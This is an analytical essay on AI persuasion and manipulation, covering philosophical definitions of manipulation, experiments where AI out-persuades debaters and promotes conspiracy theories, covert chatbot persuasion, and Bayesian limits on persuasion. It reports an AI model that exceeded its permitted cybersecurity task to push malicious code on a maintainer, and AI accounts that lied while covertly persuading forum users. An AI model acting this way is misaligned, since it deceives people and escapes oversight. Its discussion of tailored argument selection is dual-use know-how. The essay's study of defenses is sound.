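# Defending Human and Digital Minds Against Superhuman Persuasion and Direct Tampering

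## What counts as an attack on a mind

An attack on a mind is an attempt to change what someone believes, values or does by a process they would reject if they understood it. Swindlers, propagandists and cult recruiters have long done this with words alone. AI systems can hold a separate conversation with each of millions of people, and they may one day reach superhuman persuasion, the ability to influence people more than the best human persuaders can under the same conditions. Brain implants offer a way to change a mind without conversation, and so would access to the code of a digital mind. A digital mind is one that runs as software, whether an AI system or a copy of a particular brain. Nobody has yet copied a human brain, and philosophers dispute whether any AI system has a mind. The question is whether a mind can keep control of its own beliefs and values against an adversary who can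 model it in detail, write messages for it alone or, if it is software, rewrite it.

An attacker can try to change a mind by persuasion, manipulation or direct tampering. Persuasion changes what someone believes, wants or does by giving reasons that the person can inspect and reject. Manipulation influences a person by deceiving them or by bypassing or exploiting weaknesses in their reasoning. Direct tampering changes a mind by acting on its brain or code instead of through what it perceives. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes a doctor who wants a ninety-year-old patient to refuse a treatment. He knows that 90 percent of patients survive it, but he tells her, truthfully, that 10 percent do not, because he expects that wording to put her off, and it does. This is manipulation. It would have been persuasion if he had explained why he thought the treatment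 futile and left her to weigh his reasons, and direct tampering if he had altered her preference with an electrode.

Coercion changes a person's options but leaves their judgment alone. Someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint knows why they are doing it and still wants the wallet back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who says that manipulation instead leaves the options as they were and perverts the way a person reaches decisions or forms preferences.

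Defenders want to protect mental autonomy, the condition in which a mind's beliefs and values change only through processes it would endorse if it understood them. One possible defense is a cognitive firewall, a system, usually an AI, that checks, annotates or blocks information before it reaches a mind. Whether a firewall or any other defense can work depends on the offense-defense balance, meaning the resources an attack takes compared with those needed to stop it. The balance may shift as technology improves, so part of the debate concerns technological maturity, the state in which people have developed nearly every capability that physics allows and that anyone wants. A firewall also needs a rule for distinguishing attacks from arguments, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

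### Accounts of manipulation

Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as subliminal advertising is popularly imagined to do, excludes too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten everyday tactics, including guilt trips, nagging, exaggeration and gaslighting (making people doubt their own judgment), and none of them stops the target from deliberating. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend a less demanding definition of manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This covers gaslighting and the doctor's choice of wording, but not nagging, since a parent whose teenager keeps asking for a new phone knows what is going on. A still looser definition, which counts any non-rational influence, includes graphic pictures of the harms of smoking and even dressing up for a job interview.

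Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, instead treats manipulation as leading someone astray. He describes belief, desire and emotion as three psychological "levers", each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and someone making a decision should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should follow the person's own view of what there is most reason to do. Emotions should fit the facts and draw attention to things in proportion to their relevance. A person acts manipulatively when they try to move one of someone's levers away from its ideal. Examples include lying, distracting someone with a true but irrelevant remark, and sulking about where to have dinner when it is the other person's turn to choose.

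Noggle judges manipulation by the influencer's own ideals, for two reasons. First, he sees a parallel with lying, since a person who says what he believes does not lie, even if he is wrong. Second, a ban on manipulation makes little sense unless people can tell whether they are breaking it. But on this view, a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear manipulates nobody, and neither does an advertiser who believes his own advertisements. Noggle accepts both results and adds that such people may be doing wrong in other ways. This is awkward for anyone designing a defense, because the target is just as exposed whether or not the speaker is sincere.

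Peer pressure and emotional blackmail fit less well, since the victim may have no false belief or misplaced feeling and may simply give in. Some philosophers therefore simply define manipulation as trickery or pressure. In his later "Mistake Account", from 2025, Noggle tries to unite the two by arguing that yielding to pressure is also a mistake, because the person acts against their own better judgment. Shlomo Cohen, in a book of the same year, doubts that any strict definition will work. He describes a continuum from clear manipulation to clearly innocent influence, with no sharp boundary. If he is right, a firewall would have to assess degrees of manipulation.

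Gorin argues against an assumption he finds throughout this literature, that manipulation must bypass or subvert the victim's rational capacities. He points out that manipulators care whether a reason works, not whether it justifies anything. Often a bad reason works best, but sometimes a good one does. In a case he calls Trust Me, someone plans to tell you an egregious lie in two months. To make it believable, he spends the interval giving you sensible advice, sound arguments and claims you can easily verify. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. In another case, a candidate who cares only about cutting greenhouse gases wins an election by arguing persuasively for other policies that poll well. Even if those policies are the correct ones, and her voters have good reasons and act on them, she still seems to have manipulated them.

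Noggle's account can perhaps cover both examples. The would-be liar wants trust he believes he does not deserve, and the candidate keeps quiet about a plan that most of her voters oppose. Each is trying to produce a state of mind that he or she considers faulty. For defense, though, the definition matters less than the fact that nobody could find the manipulation in Gorin's cases by examining the arguments. A filter that checked each message for truth and validity would pass all of them. The evidence is in why the sender chose these arguments and what the sender left out.

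### Four test cases

Suppose an AI system drafts a thousand true arguments for a policy. It then uses a personal model, a predictive model of one individual that draws on data about that person, to choose the argument most likely to persuade a particular reader, and sends only that one. The argument contains no falsehood and does not bypass the reader's reasoning, but it can still mislead. People tend to assume, without noticing, that a strong argument is a fair sample of what there is to say, and so they infer that the overall case is strong. This argument is not a fair sample, because the system picked it from a thousand for its effect on one reader, and a reader who knew that would give it less weight.

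*Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) offers something close to a test for this. In rational manipulation, a persuader argues for a thesis she sincerely holds but deliberately withholds true information that she knows the listener might take as important evidence against it, because she fears it would mislead him. The listener has no compelling reason to expect this. Putting one's best points first does not count, and neither does leaving things out for lack of time. Breakey adds that lack of time stops being an excuse in long or repeated exchanges. An AI assistant that talks to the same person every day therefore could not use that excuse.

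The audience's expectations matter too. Jurors know that lawyers may have to withhold certain kinds of evidence, and customers know that a salesperson argues one side. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, McKenna (2025) describes a historian who claims to present the facts without spin but selects only the flattering ones, and calls this clearly manipulative. So the argument picked from a thousand is manipulation when its sender withholds the contrary evidence and pretends to be impartial. It is much less clearly manipulation when the reader knows that the sender is an advocate. A system with no view about the policy falls outside Breakey's definition, which requires sincerity, though he warns that it can still be wrong to make an argument that fails one of his conditions. Michael Klenk's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, applies to such a system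 more directly. For Klenk, manipulators are negligent because they disregard whether their method reveals to the target any reason for doing what they want.

An advertisement timed to grief is hard to classify. Suppose a company infers from a woman's messages that her mother has died, and that evening shows her an accurate advertisement for an expensive holiday. Her grief is appropriate, so the company has not induced a false emotion. Noggle discusses a man who reminds his partner of possible layoffs at her firm while they are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Her anxiety is reasonable, but it has nothing to do with the decision, and he raises it to bully her into agreeing. The advertisement works in the same way if it uses grief to give a purchase more weight than it deserves. An offer of bereavement counselling could rely on the same data and arrive at the same hour, yet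 bear directly on what she is going through, so timing alone does not settle whether an advertisement is manipulative. She might object to the surveillance in either case, but that is a separate complaint. If the advertiser sincerely believes that a holiday is what grieving people need, the advertisement is not manipulative by Noggle's test. That seems wrong, and Klenk's test does better, at least where the company never tried to find out whether the belief was true.

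A friend's frightening but accurate warning is clearly not an attack, so frightening someone is not enough to make a message an attack. Fear's function is to make people attend to danger, such as an approaching tornado. Noggle uses the term "non-rational counselling" for influence that works through feeling but moves someone toward the ideal. McKenna makes a related point about a film that shows the horrors of factory farming with hardly any narration. The film states no argument, but viewers who change their minds because of it may still be responding rationally. In another of Gorin's examples, officials spread fear through a compliant press so that a bill that increases their power will pass as a security measure. A firewall that blocked all frightening messages would stop both the officials' messages and the friend's warning.

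The remaining case has no attacker. Wei Dai, several of whose posts appear under *Human-AI Safety* on the AI Alignment Forum, has argued that even an honest, successfully aligned AI assistant, one that reliably tries to serve its user, could corrupt human values unintentionally. Machine-learning systems fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs someone has searched for because the system mishandles them, and in situations unlike their training. Human judgment about values may have the same weakness. An assistant that keeps trying suggestions to learn what its user most wants is in effect running a search, which may end at something that merely overwhelms the user's judgment, as an addictive game does. If the user asks for a moral argument, the assistant might produce one that is extremely convincing but mistaken. It could also give people new powers faster than their moral thinking can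 adjust.

This argument relies on analogy, and one reply is that people can check gut reactions against explicit reasoning, which has served them well in environments far from the one in which humans evolved. Wei Dai grants that this check often works against other humans but doubts that it would survive much stronger optimization, because feeling and reasoning can fail in the same direction, as they do whenever people argue themselves into what they already want. A milder form of the problem is less speculative. Ginis and Klein, writing in the Belgian newspaper *De Standaard* in 2026, describe conversational systems that are "not actively trying to manipulate users" but that rarely challenge them and supply the narratives they want to hear.

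None of this is manipulation under Noggle's definition, because nobody intends to lead the user astray. One can drop the requirement of intent, call the influence "manipulation-like", or blame designers who took too little care. Defenders can act without settling the question, because if a user's values drift through a process she would reject if she saw it clearly, she has lost some mental autonomy either way. A defense designed only to detect manipulators would miss that loss.

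### Why computer security is an imperfect model

Ginis and Klein treat all of this as a security problem. They propose an effort to protect minds modeled on Project Glasswing, in which the AI company Anthropic and dozens of American organizations work to strengthen critical software before attackers acquire AI systems that are good at finding its flaws. A project for minds might begin with a registry of known manipulation techniques, like the databases of vulnerabilities that software engineers keep. The comparison partly holds. When companies and fraudsters test a great many variants of a message on whole populations, they are making what Ginis and Klein call brute-force attacks, much like someone who guesses a password by trying every combination.

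They also see that the comparison breaks down because a human mind, unlike software, has no specification of its intended function. If a server sends its password file to a stranger, engineers can call that a breach because they can compare what the server did with what its makers meant it to do. But in a human mind, the susceptibility to fear that Gorin's officials exploit also makes the friend's warning work, so nobody can patch it as a bug.

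A person's own judgment can't reliably stand in for a specification, because an attack may have altered that judgment. The engineering firm Arup could easily identify its loss when a video conference full of deepfakes defrauded it of $25 million in 2024. Someone whose belief has shifted may not notice, and someone who does will typically construct a justification afterwards. A victim's later approval is therefore weak evidence that no attack occurred, so mental autonomy is defined by what the mind would endorse if it understood the process. Ginis and Klein consider an economic difference more fundamental, which is that software has owners who will pay to protect it, while human attention does not.

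The model fits digital minds better, up to a point. An operator can check a digital mind's integrity, meaning that its code, parameters and memories have changed only in authorized ways, by comparing them with a trusted copy. This check could expose direct tampering. But if the operator allows the mind to learn from conversations, the check would not flag changes left by a conversation that had talked the mind into something. Authorization may also come from a developer whose wishes differ from the mind's own.

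### Legitimate changes of value

People change their values all the time and are often glad of it, so a defender without a specification of an attack can't simply treat every change of values as a breach. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Nora Ammann's 2023 series of essays, says that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones. Ammann (2023) argues in *Premise one* that most people's values shift over a lifetime and that many are unsettled to begin with.

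Judging a change in someone's values by its result does not help much. *Choosing for Changing Selves I* illustrates the problem with the decision to become a parent. Someone may expect that having a child will change what they care about. It is unclear whether they should decide by their present values or by the ones they would have as a parent, since they may well endorse whichever values they hold at the time. Ammann therefore looks at how the change comes about. Daniel is bored by jazz but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening to it and comes to love it. Elsa comes to love it after joining a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs on its members. Both end up with the same taste, but only Elsa has a grievance. Ammann proposes that the difference lies in how far each person directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected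 it. A third listener, Finley, becomes obsessed with jazz through a video recommendation system and falls somewhere in between.

The user of the honest assistant is in a position like Finley's. On this criterion, it would matter a good deal whether she can see how her views have changed, hear the other side and stop the process. It would also matter when one asks, because a fully converted member of the cult may be free to leave but no longer want to, and the ability to stop counts for little once the process has removed the wish to.

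Ammann offers the criterion as a starting point, and readers have raised two objections to it. One is that a person's real, final values never change, only the means to them. Even then the problem remains, because those final values would have to include some view about which ways of changing the rest are acceptable. The other objection concerns changes that a person cannot halt midway but might still welcome, like crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop. Parenthood is arguably one of these. In such cases, consent beforehand has to replace the power to turn back, and it can do so only if the person has a fair idea of what the change will be like. If a drug for depression alters a patient's values in a way no one foresaw, the patient agreed to take the drug but hardly to the alteration.

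## How well AI systems persuade people today

In text conversations with strangers, the best AI systems now change people's opinions more than expert human persuaders do. The main evidence is four experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The researchers collected 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. Most of them are at Oxford University or the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. They preregistered all four experiments, filing their plans before collecting data so that they could not easily pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

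In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages for a median of 14 minutes with a partner who argued for the position, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a person or an AI. The researchers measured every effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

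The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to professional canvassers and competitive debaters. One group was roughly the top tenth of 1,154 workers who had competed in a persuasion tournament. Another was 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives the results in points on the 100-point scale.

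| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human. The human averages do not seem to mask a few exceptional persuaders, since none of the 275 people whom the researchers assessed individually in the first two experiments scored above the AI average.

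### Speed, length and the number of claims

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI systems produced 294 words in under a second. To find out how much these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to improve the debaters' performance and to handicap the AI.

The researchers brought back 43 of the debaters for eight hours of coaching. The debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation, but their results rose by only one point, which could easily be chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points. The researchers then made the AI write messages of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending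 each one. These limits lowered its result by 4.2 points and left it level with the coached debaters, so the tie came much more from the limits than from the coaching.

The researchers' explanation is that speed and length let the AI make more factual claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted and about 12 when restricted. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how far opinion moved. The restrictions also most reduced participants' ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned. Ratings of whether they felt understood fell roughly half as much. This is good evidence but not proof, because the restrictions changed speed, length and the number of claims all at once. It is also unclear why more claims should persuade. Each might add a little weight, or a longer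 list might be more likely to include the one argument that suits a particular person. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case, which a manipulator could exploit.

Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. Whether they felt that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

An earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), pointed the same way. AISI and its academic partners had 76,977 people in Britain discuss more than 700 political issues with 19 AI models. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, puts the average shift in opinion at about ten points and says that conversations were 41 to 52 percent more effective than single written messages. Larger models persuaded better, but post-training (further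 training of a finished model, here to make it persuasive) mattered more. Telling a model to fill its answers with facts also helped, while tailoring answers to the individual added little. The researchers assigned these instructions at random, so the link between factual claims and persuasion is not merely a result of better models making more claims and also persuading better.

Models could persuade people with inaccurate claims. *AI sways political opinions using false facts* (Milmo, 2025) reports that the most persuasive models gave "substantial" amounts of inaccurate information. A cognitive firewall that checked facts could therefore have flagged some of these false claims.

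Whether these results show superhuman persuasion depends on whether "the same conditions" include writing at the same speed. When they do, the AI only matched the humans. But an attacker has no reason to slow an AI down, so the unrestricted result matters more for defense. That comparison still restricted the human persuaders, because the chat software stopped them from pasting in prepared text, which a real campaign would allow. The canvassers also had to persuade strangers in writing, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that the AI's lead might not extend to face-to-face meetings or to persuaders the audience already trusts.

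### From opinions to actions

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and talked either to an AI, Claude Opus 4.6, or to one of 18 canvassers whose firm had long raised funds for the charity Save the Children. They could then donate as much of the bonus as they liked. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

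Hackenburg and colleagues correctly describe the AI as more than three times as effective, but the difference comes to 15 pence. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organization Forethought, says that this description overstates the result because gifts of a fraction of a pound may not predict larger ones. The objection seems fair. The same firm had earlier raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each, and giving that much of one's own money is a harder decision than giving up some of a small windfall.

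AI can also persuade people to take political action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which conversations with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. The size of an AI's effect on attitudes did not correlate with its effect on behavior, so a study that measures only changes in opinion gives little idea of what people would go on to do.

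Most of the change also wears off. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues asked their participants the same questions again, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 some months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers detectably affected how much they gave.

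### Promoting and correcting conspiracy theories

If people can't tell false claims from true ones, an AI should be able to talk them into a false belief roughly as easily as out of one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. An AI then argued for or against the theory. About nine in ten of the theories were false, according to checks against web sources.

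The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards. Arguing for a conspiracy theory raised belief by 13.6 points on average, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1, a difference that could be due to chance. The ordinary version promoted conspiracy theories just as readily and nearly as effectively. The true side had some advantage in producing large changes, since 16 percent of people in the first experiment who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it.

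In the third experiment, the researchers added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Promotion now raised belief by only 4.6 points, while debunking still lowered it by 11. Part of the drop came from the 15 percent of conversations in which the model was told to promote the theory but did not, and often argued against it instead. When it did argue for the theory, it had only 64 percent of its earlier effect.

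The model still misled people, although only 6 percent of its claims in favor of the theories were now plainly false, down from 23 percent. It did this by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context. This remaining effect is more troubling for anyone designing a filter, because a filter that checked one claim at a time would have passed nearly everything the model wrote.

Developers' choices greatly affect how a model changes people's beliefs. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theories even when told to promote them, and belief fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied, and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. Claude had the largest effect of the three although it made the fewest false claims, 41 percent against 89 percent for Gemini. The models differ in many other ways, but this result gives no sign that lying more makes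 an AI more convincing.

Corrections worked well, but under ideal circumstances. At the end of the first experiment, the researchers told people who had heard the case for a theory that the AI had misled them, and an AI then rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. Belief in the theory fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. The correction came at once, addressed exactly the claims the person had just read, and began with an admission of deceit. People misled by a real manipulator may never receive such a correction. The participants had also picked theories they were unsure about, so the experiments can't show how easily an AI would convert a firm skeptic or dissuade a committed believer.

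Persuasion affected what people would say in public differently from what they believed. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory and rated how likely they would be to share it. Debunking cut the share who would post in favor of the theory by 24 percentage points, while promotion raised it by no more than 9 points with any model. People may be more careful about what they repeat than about what they privately accept, although these posts were never published.

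### Covert persuasion in ordinary use

In all of these experiments, researchers paid people to talk with a persuader. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could persuade people who were using it for their own purposes. They built an assistant much like ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to use one of two versions for the next eight weeks. One version had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other was unmodified. At the end, some of the people with the unmodified version had one conversation with a chatbot that openly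 argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, and the single overt conversation moved it 0.36. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average. Here it was roughly 1.4 points on a five-point scale, so the covert effect was about a twentieth of a point and the overt effect about half a point. If opinions followed a bell curve, the overt conversation would move someone from the middle of the group past about 14 percent of the others, and the covert campaign would move them past about 1 percent.

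The researchers also treated answers about a payment of $1,500 a month as votes in an imaginary referendum. The overt conversation would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points, and the covert campaign by 1 point, which is within the margin of error.

One reason for the difference is that basic income rarely came up. The assistant mentioned it in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. This was true even though the researchers, worried by how few openings there were, had added an economics story to each user's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page. They had chosen basic income because it touches on jobs and money, which people ask chatbots about far more than abortion or immigration.

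But rarity can't be the whole explanation. Adjusting for the people who never encountered the argument raises the covert estimate only to 0.068, about a fifth of the overt effect. Users whose earlier conversations had suggested many openings for the argument later encountered it more than twice as often as users with few, but were no more persuaded. The covert mentions were also short. Conversations that contained any had a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the overt conversation. The small effect of these short mentions fits the finding that AI persuades by supplying a lot of information.

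Timing probably matters too. Velez and colleagues measured the overt effect straight after the conversation, whereas many covert mentions were days or weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the argument in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect was 0.099, nearly three times the overall figure, though these people may differ from the rest in other ways. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, AI conversations kept only about 14 percent of their effect after five to ten months. If the effect of the overt conversation about basic income faded as much, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.05, not far above the covert result. This is a rough comparison between different studies and topics, but it suggests that part of the tenfold gap arose because many of the covert effects had longer to fade before they were measured.

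Although the assistant was instructed to be discreet, users of the covert version rated it as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that tried harder to persuade users would risk losing customers, and outside auditors could catch it by comparing its chatbot's answers over time.

A determined company might still persuade people more effectively than this experiment did. Velez and colleagues gave the assistant written instructions but no post-training for persuasion, and told it to bring up basic income at most once per session. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might meet persuasive material. In a side experiment, the researchers paid users to discuss social media with the assistant, which had similar hidden instructions to present social media favorably. Users' opinions moved by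 0.168 standard deviations, and more than half of that shift remained three weeks later. This suggests that hidden instructions can work once people are discussing the relevant subject. However, few Americans have firm views on basic income, and the researchers expect smaller effects on more divisive issues.

### Two readings of the gap

Simon, a researcher at Oxford, argues that attention is the scarce resource in persuasion. Laboratory studies pay participants for theirs, but a campaign has to win it from people who mostly want to talk about something else. Elections and voting accounted for about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. People who do raise politics tend to be the most engaged, and are probably among the hardest to persuade. Simon also cites an estimate that AI persuasion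 costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is modest, given that AI can write the arguments almost for free.

Real persuaders also have rivals, whereas most of the experiments measured people's views after they had heard only one side. The conspiracy study shows how quickly a second conversation can undo the first. But persuasion can still have some effect despite opposition. Another study that Simon describes paired people with chatbots that supported a leading candidate during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. The conversations changed preferences more than traditional video advertisements do, even though both sides were presumably campaigning as usual. However, the researchers had arranged these conversations too.

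On one reading, laboratory results greatly overstate how persuasive AI is in the real world. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that every political campaign and intelligence agency can already use these systems. He argues that if the systems were as powerful as the experiments imply, signs of it should be visible by now, and he finds none. Linch gives more weight to this apparent lack of impact than to the experiments, and places AI's overall persuasive ability somewhere between that of a typical person and a typical professional. This estimate covers a broad range of skills, including building relationships and shaping what whole groups believe, which a 14-minute chat about policy hardly tests.

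The other reading is that experiments understate what AI could do, because ethical and practical limits keep researchers from trying everything an attacker would. Linch takes this seriously too, and cites results involving r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to change their minds. When OpenAI had contractors rate arguments written in the style of the forum, GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile of human contributors. Researchers in Zurich later had the same model post on the forum without telling anyone, and its accounts reached about the 98th percentile at changing minds, partly by lying. They posed as a rape victim and a trauma counselor, for instance. The jump is hard to interpret because one study used contractors' ratings and the other counted changed minds. Still, Linch has a point that the deceit makes the Zurich test more realistic, since a real manipulator would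 lie too.

The lack of visible effects is reasonable evidence that AI is not yet swinging public opinion on a large scale. It is weaker evidence against small effects, because outside observers could not detect a one-point shift in an election, and a shift that small can still decide a close race. It is weakest as evidence against attacks on particular people. Mass campaigns struggle to get people's attention, but an attacker already has the attention of an official or engineer who has to answer messages from strangers.

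AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a December review of dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants, mentions reports that state-linked groups have used AI to build false identities and get hired by Western companies. It also describes an incident from the summer of 2026 in which an AI model, while trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge, went beyond its permitted task and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. AISI cautions that such examples do not show how effective AI influence is. Finding that out would require measuring whether an AI can talk a particular person, already in conversation with it, into something with serious consequences. Measuring whether people will sign a petition or give a few pence to charity is a poor substitute.

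## Whether persuasion has an upper limit

Nobody has shown that an AI can talk an ordinary person into doing something they would find abhorrent, and it isn't obvious that any persuader could, however intelligent. People who argue about this often have different degrees of influence in mind. The table sets out the main ones, roughly in order of power.

| Level | What the persuader could do | What it would take |
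|---|---|---|
| Ordinary persuader | Win people over about as well as a good car salesman, or a friend who wants a favor | Something to offer, such as money or company, or enough knowledge to make up for having neither |
| Charismatic leader | Give some people goals they would not have chosen, such as devoting their lives to a cause | Receptive followers and a way to reach them again and again |
| Personalized mass leader | Do the same to a great many people at once, with a different appeal for each | Access to all of them, and differences between them that make tailoring worthwhile |
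| Hypnotic influence | Get someone to do certain things they would never normally do, by means they can't understand | Principles of suggestion that no human has discovered and that work on unwilling people |
| Arbitrary control | Make someone perform any action the body is capable of | Knowledge of the brain state that would produce the action, and a way to create it through the senses |

The rows describe how far a persuader can move people, while "superhuman" compares a persuader with the best humans, so superhuman persuasion doesn't correspond to any one row. An AI can beat elite debaters at shifting strangers' opinions without giving anyone a cause to live for. Someone can accept that AI already out-persuades people in some settings and still doubt that it will ever reach the last two rows.

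Charismatic leaders show the furthest that human persuasion has gone, but the historical evidence is mixed on how much of their success came from skill. Many owed a lot to circumstance. Rasputin had great influence over the last tsar and tsarina of Russia, but they believed that he could heal their sick son, and others whom he hadn't won over murdered him. If politicians had a general gift for gaining power, one would expect them to rise repeatedly in different political systems, but few have. On the other hand, Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years before they carried them out, which suggests that they didn't succeed by luck alone. An AI could also back many ambitious people at once and keep helping the ones who made progress.

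Evolution may have already brought humans near the limit of what persuasion can do, because persuading others, unlike doing advanced mathematics, has long helped people survive and reproduce. But AI's present lead in conversation seems to come from producing many factual claims very quickly, which humans never evolved to do.

### The limit for an ideal reasoner

There is an exact limit on persuading a perfectly rational listener. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a persuader who chooses what evidence to gather but must report the result honestly. The listener starts with a probability that some claim is true, called the prior. When she sees the evidence, she revises it by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, and the result is called the posterior. The limit is that her posterior, averaged over everything the evidence might turn out to be,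 must equal her prior. If she expected the evidence to raise or lower her probability on average, she should have changed it already.

Their main example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He and the judge both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. She would acquit everyone if he presented nothing, and convict only the guilty 30 percent if he always uncovered the whole truth. He does better with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows how the investigation works, so she gives an implicated defendant a 50 percent chance of being guilty, which is just enough to convict. She therefore convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty.

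No investigation could do better. If the judge convicts a fraction *c* of defendants and thinks each of them at least 50 percent likely to be guilty, those cases contribute at least 0.5 × *c* to her average belief. That average has to be 0.3, so *c* can't exceed 0.6. In general, a persuader can raise an ideal reasoner's confidence from a prior *p* to a required level *t* with a probability of at most *p*/*t*. A judge who insisted on 90 percent confidence would convict at most a third of these defendants. Someone who gives a claim a 1 percent chance of being true, and would act on it only at 90 percent, will act at most about 1 percent of the time. An ideal reasoner can therefore defend itself by demanding more evidence before acting.

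The prosecutor gains only because the verdict depends on a threshold. Kamenica and Gentzkow plot his payoff against the judge's belief in guilt, which gives a step from 0 to 1 at 50 percent. His best average payoff at each starting belief is the height of the lowest concave curve that never falls below that step. Here the curve rises in a straight line from 0, when the judge is certain of innocence, to 1 at 50 percent, so its height at her starting belief of 30 percent is 0.6. If his payoff rose in proportion to her belief, the curve would coincide with it and he would gain nothing. The judge gains nothing from his investigation, because she would reach the same 70 correct verdicts out of 100 by acquitting everyone.

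Persistence doesn't help against such a listener, because a series of honest reports is equivalent to one long report and is subject to the same limit. But real persuasion breaks nearly every assumption behind the result. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed his investigation, whereas a reader who receives one argument picked from a thousand usually doesn't know about the other 999. If she treats it as a fair sample, her average belief can shift. Something like this probably happened in the conspiracy theory experiments, where an AI moved people by similar amounts in whichever direction the researchers had assigned. Ideal reasoners who knew that the AI had been assigned a side would have shown no average shift toward that side.

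The theorem also assumes that the judge's preferences are fixed and that the prosecutor cannot pay her or otherwise change what she stands to gain. It limits what a persuader can make her believe, and so what she will do, but not how far he can change what she wants. It does not cover flattery, friendship, threats or slow changes of taste.

The persuader may also lack the knowledge of the target's prior belief that the theorem assumes. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), the prosecutor doesn't know the judge's prior, only that the court convicts 40 percent of defendants. If the court convicts at 50 percent confidence, that figure fits any prior probability of guilt from 20 to 70 percent. The prior is 20 percent if half of the convicted defendants and none of the acquitted are guilty, and 70 percent if all of the convicted and half of the acquitted are. A prosecutor with so little information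 can't calculate the best investigation. A personal model of the judge would narrow the range, which is partly why such models are valuable to an attacker.

### Steering choices in simple games

How far a persuader can move real people is an empirical question. In the most relevant experiments, researchers fit a model to people's responses, search it for inputs that produce a chosen response, and then try those inputs on new people. An attacker with a model of one particular person would use the same method, though the models in these experiments usually describe people in general.

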